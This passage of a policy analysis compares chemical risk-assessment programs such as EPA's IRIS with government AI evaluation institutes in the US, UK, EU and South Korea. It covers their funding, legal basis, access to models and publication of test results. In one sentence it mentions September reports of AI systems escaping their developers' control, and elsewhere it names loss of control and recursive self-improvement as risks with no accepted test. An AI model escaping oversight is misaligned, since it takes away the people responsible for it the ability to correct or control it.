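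These studies mostly measure survival, which is only one part of durability. Carpenter and Lewis deliberately left out agencies that budget cuts had made ineffective but not closed. Under their rules, what happened to IRIS in 2018 and to NIOSH in 2025 would not count as termination.

### Comparing bodies under the same administration

The chemical programs can also be compared on the other parts of durability, but there are too few of them for statistics, and their features occur together. For example, the EPA offices that collect fees also make the decisions companies legally need, so it is hard to say how much the fees contribute to durability.

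Who holds the White House probably matters more than any institutional feature. IRIS had the same legal basis, location and type of funding from 2018 through 2024, but it completed no assessments between August 2018 and December 2020, and then nine by January 2025. Its design therefore cannot explain the difference in output, only how easily a hostile administration could stop the work.

The fairest test therefore compares bodies that faced the same administration. Five of the six were operating in January 2025. The four that still operate each had at least one task or decision written into law, and IRIS, the fifth, had none. This agrees with Lewis's result, but there were other differences. IRIS had unusually determined opponents in industry, and EPA and the health department had different leaders.

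The table shows whether each of seven features went with each part of durability. These are judgments based on a handful of cases, and the reasons follow.

| Feature | Survival | Output | Freedom to report | Use of findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory mandate | Helped against presidents, not against Congress | Helped if the duty was specific and enforceable | Helped a little if the law ordered publication | Little effect |
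| Legal duty to use the output | Helped | Helped a little | Hurt where companies were seeking approval | Helped |
| Income from fees | Probably helped a little | Helped a little | Probably hurt | No clear effect |
| Distance from regulators | Little effect, and may have hurt | Unclear | Helped against regulators, not against agency leaders | Mixed |
| Broad set of users | Little effect | Little effect | Little effect | Helped |
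| Steady output | Little effect | Not applicable | Little effect | Helped |
| Open review | Little effect | Cost time | Helped | Helped in court, but supplied critics with quotations |

### A mandate in law

A law should protect a program because an administration can't repeal the law and supporters can ask a court to enforce it. NIOSH is the best example, since it recovered its staff after the health department tried to lay off most of them. The clearest exception is the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed by withholding money, without changing the law.

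Some of the advantage Lewis found may come from politics rather than the law itself. Congress tends to pass laws for bodies that already have supporters, and those supporters would help with or without a statute.

A specific duty, like the one behind the court order on screening coal miners, protects a program better than a general research mandate like the one NIOSH's toxicologists had. It also helps if someone is ready to sue. Boyd gives the example of chlorpyrifos, a widely used pesticide. EPA took more than a decade to act after evidence emerged that it harms the developing brain, and did so only after federal courts repeatedly ordered it to. The requirement that ATSDR revise its profiles every three years had much less effect, and its profile of PFAS took 12 years.

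One program's legal deadlines can hurt another program that has none. In 2018, the deadlines in the Toxic Substances Control Act gave EPA's leaders a reason to lend nearly all the IRIS staff to the chemicals office part-time.

A mandate may also have protected what scientists could report. PFNA allows a rough comparison, because both ATSDR and IRIS assessed it. ATSDR, which Congress had ordered to produce profiles, published a safe level. EPA, which had no such order, has withheld the completed IRIS report. Timing explains some of the difference, because ATSDR finished its profile in 2021 and IRIS finished its report in April 2025, under an administration that wanted less regulation.

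### Required use and fees

IRIS values had influence mostly through habit and agency guidance, so a memo was enough to weaken it. An office is harder to close when people legally need what it produces, such as pesticide registrations or certified respirators. The staff who certified respirators and screened miners were among the first at NIOSH to return.

Required use gave both EPA's new-chemical reviews and the Report on Carcinogens influence, but only the reviews offered something companies wanted. A chemical company wants EPA's approval, so it has a reason to keep the office that grants it running. It does not want its product listed in the Report on Carcinogens, and the law makes it disclose a listing to customers. Styrene manufacturers sued over the listing of styrene. Industry's support for the EPA office came with pressure for favorable answers, and several EPA scientists who reviewed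 new chemicals alleged that managers had pushed them to play down hazards.

Fees should make an office less dependent on a hostile Congress. The amended Toxic Substances Control Act created a separate fund for the chemical program's fees, which EPA may keep and spend on specified purposes (GAO, 2019). The fund has not prevented a shortage of staff. EPA must also refund the fee when it misses the deadline for reviewing a new chemical, so an office that falls behind loses some of the money it needs to catch up.

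Fees do not appear necessary for survival, since NIOSH and ATSDR have lasted on appropriations. Fees would not have prevented the 2018 pause either, because IRIS already had its money when EPA's leaders stopped its work. IRIS would probably also have struggled to find anyone willing to pay voluntarily, because a new toxicity value often raised costs for the companies that could afford a fee.

### Independence and the loss of allies

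"Independence" means different things in the research on agency survival and in the debate over IRIS. Boin and colleagues looked at a body's distance from the president and from other agencies. IRIS was separate only from the EPA offices that write rules.

This separation gave its scientists some protection from the rule-writing offices but none from the administrator, who oversaw both. NIOSH was further from its regulator, which is in a different department, but NIOSH's own department still tried to lay off most of its staff.

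Separation also left IRIS with fewer allies inside EPA, because the program offices had less of a stake in assessments they no longer drafted. Thirty years after the work moved to the science office, Fotouhi cited the program offices' complaints about being left out as a reason to end IRIS, and praised EPA's reorganization for bringing science "closer to the regulatory programs".

IRIS still had supporters in the program offices, but the political appointees above them decided whether the program continued. The program offices also stood to gain some of the science office's scientists when EPA broke it up. Former officials were freer to object. Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, once a senior official in the science office, warned in a statement from the Environmental Protection Network of "a fragmented system that slows protections down".

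Boyd doubts that insulating science from politics can solve the problem. He argues that when the evidence is uncertain, someone still has to decide how much uncertainty to accept and whom to protect, and more research won't settle that. This is a good reason not to expect too much from independence, but a weaker reason to abandon it, because an office under pressure to approve a chemical has its own motives for deciding those questions in favor of approval.

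The tension is easier to manage if regulators help decide what an assessment covers but not what it concludes. By 2017, IRIS staff began each assessment by asking the offices that would use it what it should cover. The change came late and did not win over the chemicals office. But officials elsewhere welcomed it, and the staff still reached their own scientific conclusions.

### Users and enemies

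IRIS had many users in EPA, in the states and abroad. They had good reason to want it to continue, but they didn't save it.

Part of the explanation may be that a published toxicity value is free and stays available after the program closes. Users lose future updates and values for new chemicals, but they may not notice for years, whereas a coal miner who misses a black lung screening notices immediately. At NIOSH, a few groups that faced an immediate loss and had supporters in Congress seem to have achieved more than the many scattered users of IRIS.

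Wide use also created opposition. Companies began to dispute the program's values as regulators came to depend on them. In early 2026 IRIS had hardly any staff left, but Bloomberg Government reported that the American Chemistry Council still wanted to eliminate it. The National Association of Manufacturers also supported closing it.

ATSDR had a similar experience with its draft on PFOA and PFOS. The draft's safe levels could have raised the military's cleanup costs, even though nobody was required to use them.

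A program that published only uncontroversial findings would avoid such fights but rarely change anything. The companies that lose from a stricter value have an advantage in these fights because they are few and can estimate the cost. The people who gain from it, such as the neighbors of a sterilization plant, are many, and most have never heard of a unit risk. Broad use therefore gives a program little protection unless some of the users are organized and have something to lose soon.

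### Steady output

If politicians close agencies after seeing them fail, regular output should protect a program. Slowness did hurt IRIS. GAO's high-risk listing gave the program's critics a respectable source to cite, and EPA's air office used an industry-funded value for formaldehyde because the IRIS value was out of date.

EPA's IRIS program survived its least productive years. EPA's leaders paused it in 2018, soon after it had met every internal deadline for five months, and broke it up in 2025, just after it completed a run of major assessments. Other offices also show little link between output and survival. The Office of Technology Assessment closed despite having published about 750 reports. EPA's chemicals office remains open, although it misses most of its deadlines for new chemicals.

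Productivity may even have increased the danger to a program, because each new value for a chemical like arsenic or formaldehyde gave some company or agency a new reason to object. Steady output was still useful, since regulators stop using outdated values, but it can't be expected to protect a program from people who dislike the results.

### Open review

Open review protects mainly against secret interference, such as the changes other agencies could make to IRIS drafts before 2009. The first interagency review became much faster once EPA published the other agencies' comments, but EPA took control of the schedule at the same time, so publication explains only part of the speedup.

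A public record also helped in court. The judges in the Huntsman case upheld EPA's use of the ethylene oxide value because the agency could point to a reasoned answer to each objection.

Open review doesn't have to cause long delays, since four IRIS assessments of PFAS chemicals got through public comment and outside review fairly quickly. Still, the usual complaint about it is that it never ends. Boyd argues that scientists can always do more research to reduce uncertainty a little further, so anyone who benefits from delay can ask for more research. He cites a 2009 National Academies study that called regulatory risk assessment "bogged down".

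Openness is of little use when an agency's leaders simply decline to publish, as they did with the final report on PFNA.

### When the program ends and its values remain

EPA acted against IRIS in two stages. According to ProPublica, it spent about a year reassigning most of the program's scientists, then challenged the science in their assessments in an April 2026 memo. The second stage was necessary because a published value stays influential even without staff. The No IRIS Act likewise targets the use of the assessments rather than their production.

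The wide use of IRIS values did little to protect the program, but it has done more to preserve the values themselves. A state that wrote an IRIS value into a cleanup standard keeps that standard after EPA closes the program unless the state decides to change it. NIOSH, by contrast, survived, but some of its studies of workers lost nine months that may be hard to make up.

The remaining IRIS values will lose some of their usefulness as new studies appear. On its *Integrated Risk Information System* page, EPA now tells users to make sure a value is "consistent with the most current scientific literature" before relying on it. That used to be the program's job, and even IRIS had fallen behind on it. A state agency without its own toxicologists can't easily take over this work, and may have no good way to judge whether an old value still holds when a company brings in a newer study.

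## How AI evaluation institutes are funded, controlled and published

When EPA dismantled IRIS, the program left behind a public database. By contrast, the American center that tests AI models still has staff, money and early access to new models, but it has published little of what it finds since June 2026. Much of its recent history is a dispute over which officials may give it orders.

### A unit that no law created

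Congress created NIST, the center's parent agency, but the Biden administration set up the center on its own authority. The Trump administration could therefore rename it twice and change its instructions without a vote in Congress. In June 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

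IRIS had the same weak legal basis. Unlike the EPA, which houses IRIS, NIST does not regulate the products its staff test. As a result, the center does not face the pressure a rule-writing office can apply, but nobody in the department needs its results to make a legal decision.

### What the companies agreed to

NIST signed the center's first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave the center's staff access to each company's major new models before and after release. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to provide early access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the agreements as voluntary and says the testing focuses on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.

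The center oversees an interagency group, TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), for these tests. Its members come from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health, among others, and bring knowledge of weapons and disease that a standards agency lacks. TRAINS has not disclosed which tests it will use, so outside scientists cannot examine its methods as the National Academies examined those of IRIS.

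The center cannot delay a release. If it finds that a model is dangerous, the company may fix the model, release it anyway or stop sharing new models with the center.

### The order of June 2, 2026

President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2, after postponing it in May. The order gives the leading role in testing to other agencies. The Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must develop a classified way to measure what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model" (letter from the Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The NSA then determines which systems have reached that threshold, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

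The order asks developers to share such models with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Early access is meant to give the government and the developer time to find and fix flaws. Developers can also work with the government to choose trusted partners, who would use the model before its public release to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

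Companies take part in the testing voluntarily. The NSA's director decides when the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers, so a company could hand over a model without learning everything the testers found.

The order does not guarantee the center much of a role. In Davis Wright Tremaine's reading, the new assessments may build on evaluations the center has already done. Some officials thought the order gave the center's existing work to a new group, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal.

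### A limit on the center's money

Congress's explanatory statement for fiscal 2026, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, directs "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million to the center. NIST could therefore spend less than $10 million on the center and still follow the instruction. Like the statements that covered IRIS, this one lacks the force of law.

The president's fiscal 2027 request would raise the center's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). Gates and Szakal do not explain why their starting figure is $1 million above the limit. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs as a whole by about 14 percent, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The House proposed slightly less, $725.4 million.

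The request shows that the administration was not trying to deprive the center of money. But its stated purposes include the worldwide adoption of American AI and "marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", as well as testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats and studying Chinese models. EPA never asked IRIS to promote chemical sales. A center that both promotes American AI and tests models has a reason to publicize a Chinese model's flaws and keep quiet about an American model's, even if nobody orders it to.

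The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also presents AI research at NIST as a way to make the country more competitive. The two chambers still have to agree on a final funding amount. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that current stopgap funding expires on December 11 and that neither the amounts nor any protective conditions are settled.

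### Two directors and a halt to public reports

In April 2026 the center got a new director, but the administration fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News reports that the head of NIST has also served as the center's acting director since then.

Also around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage the center with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters reported this in October, citing the technology news site The Information, which cited a senior Commerce official. If the account is right, the department offered to share control of the center months before the offer became public.

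On June 9, a week after the executive order, Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal (*White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*) that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while the government carried out the order. Cairncross was one of those officials. The center could still test models and share its results inside the government.

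The Journal's unnamed sources tied the decision to fears that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Anthropic had at first limited Mythos to selected companies and organizations, which used it to look for security flaws, and it released a public version with more safeguards the same week. A White House spokeswoman did not discuss the pause but told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the move had intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful AI systems.

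Republican senator Ted Budd objected in a letter he sent to Cairncross and Kratsios on June 26. He supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". His main example was the center's warning to American businesses about security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He also argued that other researchers and testing groups learn from published results.

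The security reason is better than the one OMB gave for hiding agencies' comments on IRIS drafts. A report that explained how testers got a model to break into a network could help someone else do it. But testers can publish a result without the method. The center's May 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked models by combining nine widely used public benchmarks, which would probably not help an attacker. A rule against publishing dangerous details would have dealt with the risk without stopping the reports.

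The halt may not have been complete, since NIST's page for the center lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which came out only in June. In July NIST also announced a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as supplying exclusive data for grading models in selected areas. The halt has probably hurt the public most in the case of American models that companies share before release, because outsiders cannot run the tests themselves.

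### A testing framework that stays secret

The White House finished its framework for voluntary testing in August but has not published it. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* reports that the White House is keeping the document secret for national security reasons and because it is still changing. Some people in the industry complained that they had received little guidance on how the framework would work.

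Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that members of Congress had attacked the wider approach as "ad-hoc" while the administration worked out safety measures with companies in secret. ABC News reported that Congress also began asking that month why the center's reports had stopped.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. Cairncross's office later sent a letter declining to hand over key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

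National security is a weaker argument for hiding the framework than for hiding test results. The government could disclose who tests a model, how long they have, who sees the results and who settles disagreements, and none of this would reveal how to misuse anything. OMB kept its comments on IRIS drafts secret, but GAO could still describe the steps of the review and measure how long each one took, which nobody outside the government can yet do for AI testing.

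In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked leading companies to join a voluntary safety pact and practice "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not explained how it will check whether they comply.

### Moving closer to the White House

On October 12 Reuters, again citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to AI decisions. The same month, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his AI czar.

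On November 8 ABC News carried a somewhat different account by the Associated Press. Two former government officials told the AP that the White House arrangement was informal and that the center's officials had only recently been asked to report there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement. An informal arrangement is hard for Congress or the courts to examine, because the center still belongs to the Commerce Department on paper.

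Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would run such institutions. Another danger is that a White House could use test results against a company it dislikes. Earlier in 2026 the administration had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". There is no evidence that the dispute affected the center's tests. But a company in Anthropic's position might worry about who will read the results, and it can stop sharing its models if it does.

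Others think the change could help, because officials who work beside the president's advisers can warn them before a dangerous model comes out, while a tiny unit in a standards agency is easy to ignore. The center might also get more money, although the request for $28 million was not a result of the October plan, which came later.

Both readings may be right, because they concern different parts of durability. The administration may use the center's findings more while the public sees fewer of them. The center also began losing its independence well before October. It was fully inside the Commerce Department when officials told it to stop publishing, and being there did not protect it, just as being in the science office did not protect IRIS from EPA's administrator.

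Another drawback of closeness to the White House is that advisers leave. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* reports that Susie Wiles, who had coordinated the administration's work on AI for about eight months, is no longer chief of staff. The White House has been trying to fill the gap she and others left. By the autumn, seven senior officials had some claim to direct federal AI testing: the commerce and Treasury secretaries, the heads of the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, Kratsios, Cairncross and Clayton. Any of them might help the center, but it is unclear which could overrule the others.

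### The UK institute

British ministers created the UK institute in 2023 out of a taskforce that had started with £100 million. They put it inside the government's science and technology department without needing an act of Parliament, so its legal position is about as weak as the US center's. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator.

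The British institute has far more money than the US center, whose $10 million is about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year, broadly in line with the £66 million a year the institute has reported. By 2025 it employed more than 100 technical staff, enough to build its own tests, including simulated computer networks for a model to attack, and run them on each important new model.

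Companies give the UK institute access to their models voluntarily, as they do in the United States. In late 2024 the UK and US institutes together tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published joint reports. The UK institute has also released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, so that other researchers can repeat or adapt its tests.

It continued to publish after the US center stopped, and in December 2026 it released a report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

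British testers depend on American companies, and through them on the American government. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which cites Politico. The stated aim was to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters.

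British law would not stop a minister from giving the UK institute the instruction that Cairncross gave the US center. The UK institute has published more than the US center because successive British governments have paid for the work and allowed it. So far the institute has survived a change of governing party and a change of name. That is a better start than the US center has had, but the record is short compared with the 40 years of IRIS.

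### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office can require AI companies to cooperate, whereas the American and British institutes have to ask. The European Commission, the EU's executive, established the office by its own decision in January 2024. The AI Act, adopted later that year, gave the Commission powers over companies that make general-purpose AI models and required it to entrust the work to the office.

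The Commission can first require a company to hand over documents about a model. If the documents do not show whether the company is complying, or if the model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. For an evaluation, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can trigger an evaluation by sending the office a formal alert.

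If the evaluation finds a problem, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU. A company that refuses access or breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the act as adopted, the Commission could begin enforcing these rules on August 2, 2026, so there is little experience yet to judge them by.

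The EU AI Office resembles EPA's chemicals office more than it resembles IRIS, because the same organization examines a product and decides what its maker must do. The Red Book accepted this arrangement as long as the agency kept its scientific judgment separate from its decision. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models it considers to pose systemic risk, but it does not require the office to publish its evaluations. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell which parts of a decision rest on evidence and which on policy.

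The AI Office is also less independent than its legal powers suggest. It is a department of the Commission, whose political leaders make the final decisions and negotiate trade with the United States. They could decline to use a power the law gives them. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which can cancel or reduce it.

The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them worked on promoting AI, legal questions or other parts of the act. So although it is formally better protected than the UK institute, it probably has fewer people who can test a model.

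### South Korea's institute

South Korea's general law on AI, usually called the AI Basic Act, names the country's AI Safety Institute but guarantees it little. The institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a government-funded research body. The National Assembly passed the act a month later, and it took effect in January 2026.

Under the law, the science minister "may" operate an institute to analyze AI risks, develop ways to evaluate safety, and work with other countries. The government may also contribute to its costs. Because neither provision creates a duty, a minister could close the institute without breaking the law, and nobody could go to court to demand an evaluation, the way miners' supporters in the United States did to demand black lung screening.

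The law does require developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to identify and reduce the risks, and to report the results to the minister. The institute may support that work, but its section of the law gives it no power to demand a model. The law also lists the institute's tasks, which makes it harder for a new government to argue that nobody authorized them. Fotouhi could make that argument against IRIS, and an American official could make it against the US center today.

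### The four institutes compared

The table gives the arrangements as of December 2026. "Who can overrule" means the officials who could stop a test or a publication, whether or not they have done so.

| Institute | Legal basis | Budget | Access to models | Right to publish | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US center | Executive decision, 2023 | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026; the president requested $28.0 million for 2027 | Voluntary agreements; public models without permission | None in law; officials paused its reports in June 2026 | Commerce secretary and White House; the NSA's director controls the sharing of assessments under the June order |
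| UK institute | Ministers' decision, 2023 | About £66 million a year | Voluntary agreements; the White House has asked companies to delay access | None in law; publishes regularly | The responsible minister |
| EU AI Office | Commission decision, 2024, with powers from the AI Act | Part of the Commission's budget | The Commission can demand it and fine a company that refuses | No duty to publish evaluations; the Commission must list models with systemic risk | The Commission's leaders; EU courts can review decisions and fines |
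| South Korea's institute | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, which permits but does not require it | Government contributions, with no amount fixed in the act | No power of its own to demand models | No guarantee in the act | The science minister |

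## Where the comparison between chemicals and AI fails

The chemical programs are an imperfect guide to the future of AI evaluation institutes, which have little history of their own because the oldest date from 2023. AI testers get their evidence differently, work on products that change within months, and have different supporters and opponents. Some of these differences leave them weaker than IRIS was, and others help them.

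### Who controls the evidence

IRIS staff relied mostly on published studies. The American Chemistry Council could dispute the study of sterilizer workers, but it could not stop EPA from reading it. Anyone who wants to test a commercial AI model before release usually needs the developer to give them access, and a developer that expects a bad result can refuse.

Evidence about chemicals was not always so open. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay on what AI policy can learn from environmental health regulation, reports that DuPont's toxicologists linked low doses of PFAS to enlarged livers in rats around 1961, and that the company suppressed the evidence. Scientists can give a chemical to rats, or look for it in people's blood, without the maker's help, so public research was able to catch up, though decades later. Outsiders can also test an AI model once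 it is on sale, but that is too late to fix problems before release. Models that anyone can download are closer to chemicals, because outsiders can study them without the developer's help.

A government can also block access when the company is willing to give it. The White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold models from the UK institute, including ones that both companies launched on September 22, 2026, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". Kelly counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British testers. The administration later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph.

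The AI institutes' dependence on consent for access is probably their most serious weakness compared with EPA's IRIS program. No foreign government could have kept a published toxicology study from EPA.

### Findings that go out of date in weeks

The Telegraph reported the reversal on October 11, nineteen days after the launch, when it was too late for the British to test those models before release. A nineteen-day delay would have mattered little at IRIS, where the first White House review of a draft took seven and a half months on average.

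If a report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which became widely available in July 2026, had been delayed that long, it would have come out in February 2027. OpenAI launched the first GPT-6 models covered by the White House request about eleven weeks after GPT-5.6 got its clearance, so the report would have described a model that many customers had already replaced. An official who wanted to bury an AI finding could largely do so by delaying it until the next model came out, without disputing it or refusing to publish it.

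The speed of AI development also has an advantage, because developers can change a model. Nobody could make ethylene oxide less toxic, so a bad finding could only hurt the companies that made it. If testers find that a model gives too much help with cyberattacks, the developer can add a safeguard and still release the model. That gives companies a reason to want the finding, at least in private. It also lets them reply easily to a published finding by saying that it describes an old version. Denka, by contrast, spent years on new modeling to argue that the chloroprene value was out of date, and failed to change it.

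### What a bad result leads to

A stricter IRIS value could lead to new equipment, a bigger cleanup or a lawsuit. AI test results don't bind companies in the United States or Britain, so companies have less reason to fight the results or act on them.

That was the formal position in June 2026, when the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff officials would approve access "customer by customer". About two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared the model for wide release, ending a preview limited to about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan 2026).

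CNBC reported that officials had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Hess reported that the industry worried the voluntary review was not really voluntary (*OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 model on staggered basis*, 2026).

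IRIS had no formal power either, and its values mattered because regulators used them. But when EPA used a value in a rule, it had to explain why, and Huntsman could challenge that explanation in court. In June, there was no rule for OpenAI to challenge and no finding for the public to read. It isn't clear how much the test results influenced the decision to clear the model. AI testing may therefore come to matter as much to companies as toxicity values did, while leaving much less of a record.

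### Security agencies as allies

The Defense Department saw IRIS mostly as a source of cleanup costs. Defense and intelligence agencies have more reason to want AI tests, because the tests can show them what an enemy could do with a model.

This may be part of why the Trump administration kept the US center. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay from early 2025, argued for keeping it when nearly all its staff were on probation and easy to fire. The writer disliked much of the Biden administration's AI policy but thought that assessing biological and cyber threats was obviously a job for government. It also helped that the institute had "no regulatory powers". IRIS had no such powers either, and that did not reassure its critics, but unlike the institute, it could not offer them protection from a foreign enemy.

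For now, the security agencies' support makes the US center more likely to survive, but it also brings secrecy, which has already reduced what the center publishes. The support may also have limits, because the military uses AI models as well as worrying about them. A finding against a model it relied on could put the military in the position the Air Force was in with trichloroethylene. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

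### What a test score means

Multiplying a chemical's unit risk by an exposure gives an estimate of extra cancers. AI testers have no comparable calculation. If a model answers 70 percent of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, nobody can convert that score into a number of extra attacks, because that number depends on who uses the model, what else they would need for an attack, and how well the safeguards hold up.

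AI tests also become outdated. According to *On the US AI Safety Institute*, by early 2025 people commonly described AI evaluation as in crisis because the best models beat new tests so quickly. The essay favored testing models on tasks over testing their knowledge. The UK institute's simulated computer networks, which test models on tasks, are closer to real use but still don't give the probability of an attack.

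Some of the dangers have no accepted test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, gives the examples of people losing control of an AI system and of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, was analyzing an OpenAI proposal for the US center to develop such tests with the companies. She argues that whoever defines the benchmark decides what counts as dangerous. Companies could therefore shape the result even if the government's name is on the method.

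IRIS had decades of guidelines behind it, and companies still fought for years over the slope of one dose-response curve. An AI company can dispute a result more easily because AI evaluation has less established guidelines. But AI testers have an advantage over toxicologists because they can sometimes show the harm directly. Anyone with the logs can see that a model broke into a test network, whereas nobody can identify which cancers near a sterilization plant were caused by its emissions.

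### Comparisons that others have made

The essay on forever chemicals makes the fullest published case for the comparison. It likens AI today to chemical regulation in the 1970s, when federal agencies got very different risk estimates from the same studies because each used its own assumptions. The Red Book later gave the agencies common steps but did not settle which assumptions to use. The 1970s are a better match for AI today than IRIS in 2018, which had a settled procedure that outside scientists had endorsed.

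The essay's main lesson is that whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions. Its best example is radiation. American regulators have long assumed that any dose, however small, adds some risk of cancer, and in 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon that assumption. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider it and to adopt fixed limits within eighteen months. According to the essay, the order cited no supporting evidence.

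EPA later backed away from the ethylene oxide value, which fits this pattern. In AI, the equivalent assumption is the score at which a model counts as dangerous. Outsiders could argue about the radiation model, but the June 2026 executive order has officials set the AI threshold for cyberattacks through a classified process, which makes it harder to challenge.

The comparison works less well for the kind of harm each field assesses. The essay's concern is damage that builds up, such as a hiring system that ranks certain candidates a little lower every time. Toxicity values usually address that sort of slow harm, but the institutes mostly test for sudden disasters, which is more like checking whether a storage tank might explode.

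This matters for public support. The essay quotes Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert, who argued that people stop trusting risk assessors who ignore what angers them. Many parents would notice an AI companion aimed at their children, but few people would notice if the government stopped testing models for virology skills, just as few noticed what was happening to IRIS.

The essay also acknowledges that the number of chemicals is reasonably finite, while AI models keep multiplying and a small change can make one much safer or more dangerous. It adds that restrictions on AI can interfere with free expression, unlike restrictions on solvents. Keeping risk assessment distinct from risk management, as the essay advises, is a sound way to make officials admit which choices are political, but the history of IRIS gives less reason to expect that this separation will protect the assessors.

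Other writers have compared AI with vehicles. An Associated Press article carried by ABC News contrasts AI testing with car safety, where federal researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set standards. A crash test is a good model for publishing test data, but it comes close to reproducing the actual harm, and the government doesn't need the manufacturer's permission to crash a car that is already on sale. Khan reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework proposes testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

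As the forever chemicals essay notes, choosing an analogy for AI also means taking a side on who should control it. Comparing AI to aircraft supports creating a licensing agency. Comparing it to chemicals mainly gives reason to expect a long fight over methods, and doesn't make clear who should run the tests.

### Why OpenAI wants more government testing

The largest difference is what companies have asked for. The American Chemistry Council wanted to eliminate IRIS. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the executive order, asks Congress to make the US center permanent by law, fund it properly and let it hire faster. Under its proposal, once the center was ready, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for testing before release, then publish the findings and their response.

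The center could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If the center missed its legal deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. Khan thinks this makes "mandatory" testing closer to advisory, and points out that the requirement would be weakest when the testers had the most work.

A similar rule applied to makers of new chemicals until 2016, when Congress required them to wait for EPA's decision. EPA has missed most of its deadlines since. If the US center were that slow under OpenAI's rule, most new models could come out before it finished testing them.

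OpenAI may want testing as a substitute for stricter law. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* that Altman urged lawmakers to pay for more testing and to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch. OpenAI's plan would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that the override could remove laws already in force, such as California's, years before the center has working methods, with nothing ready to replace them.

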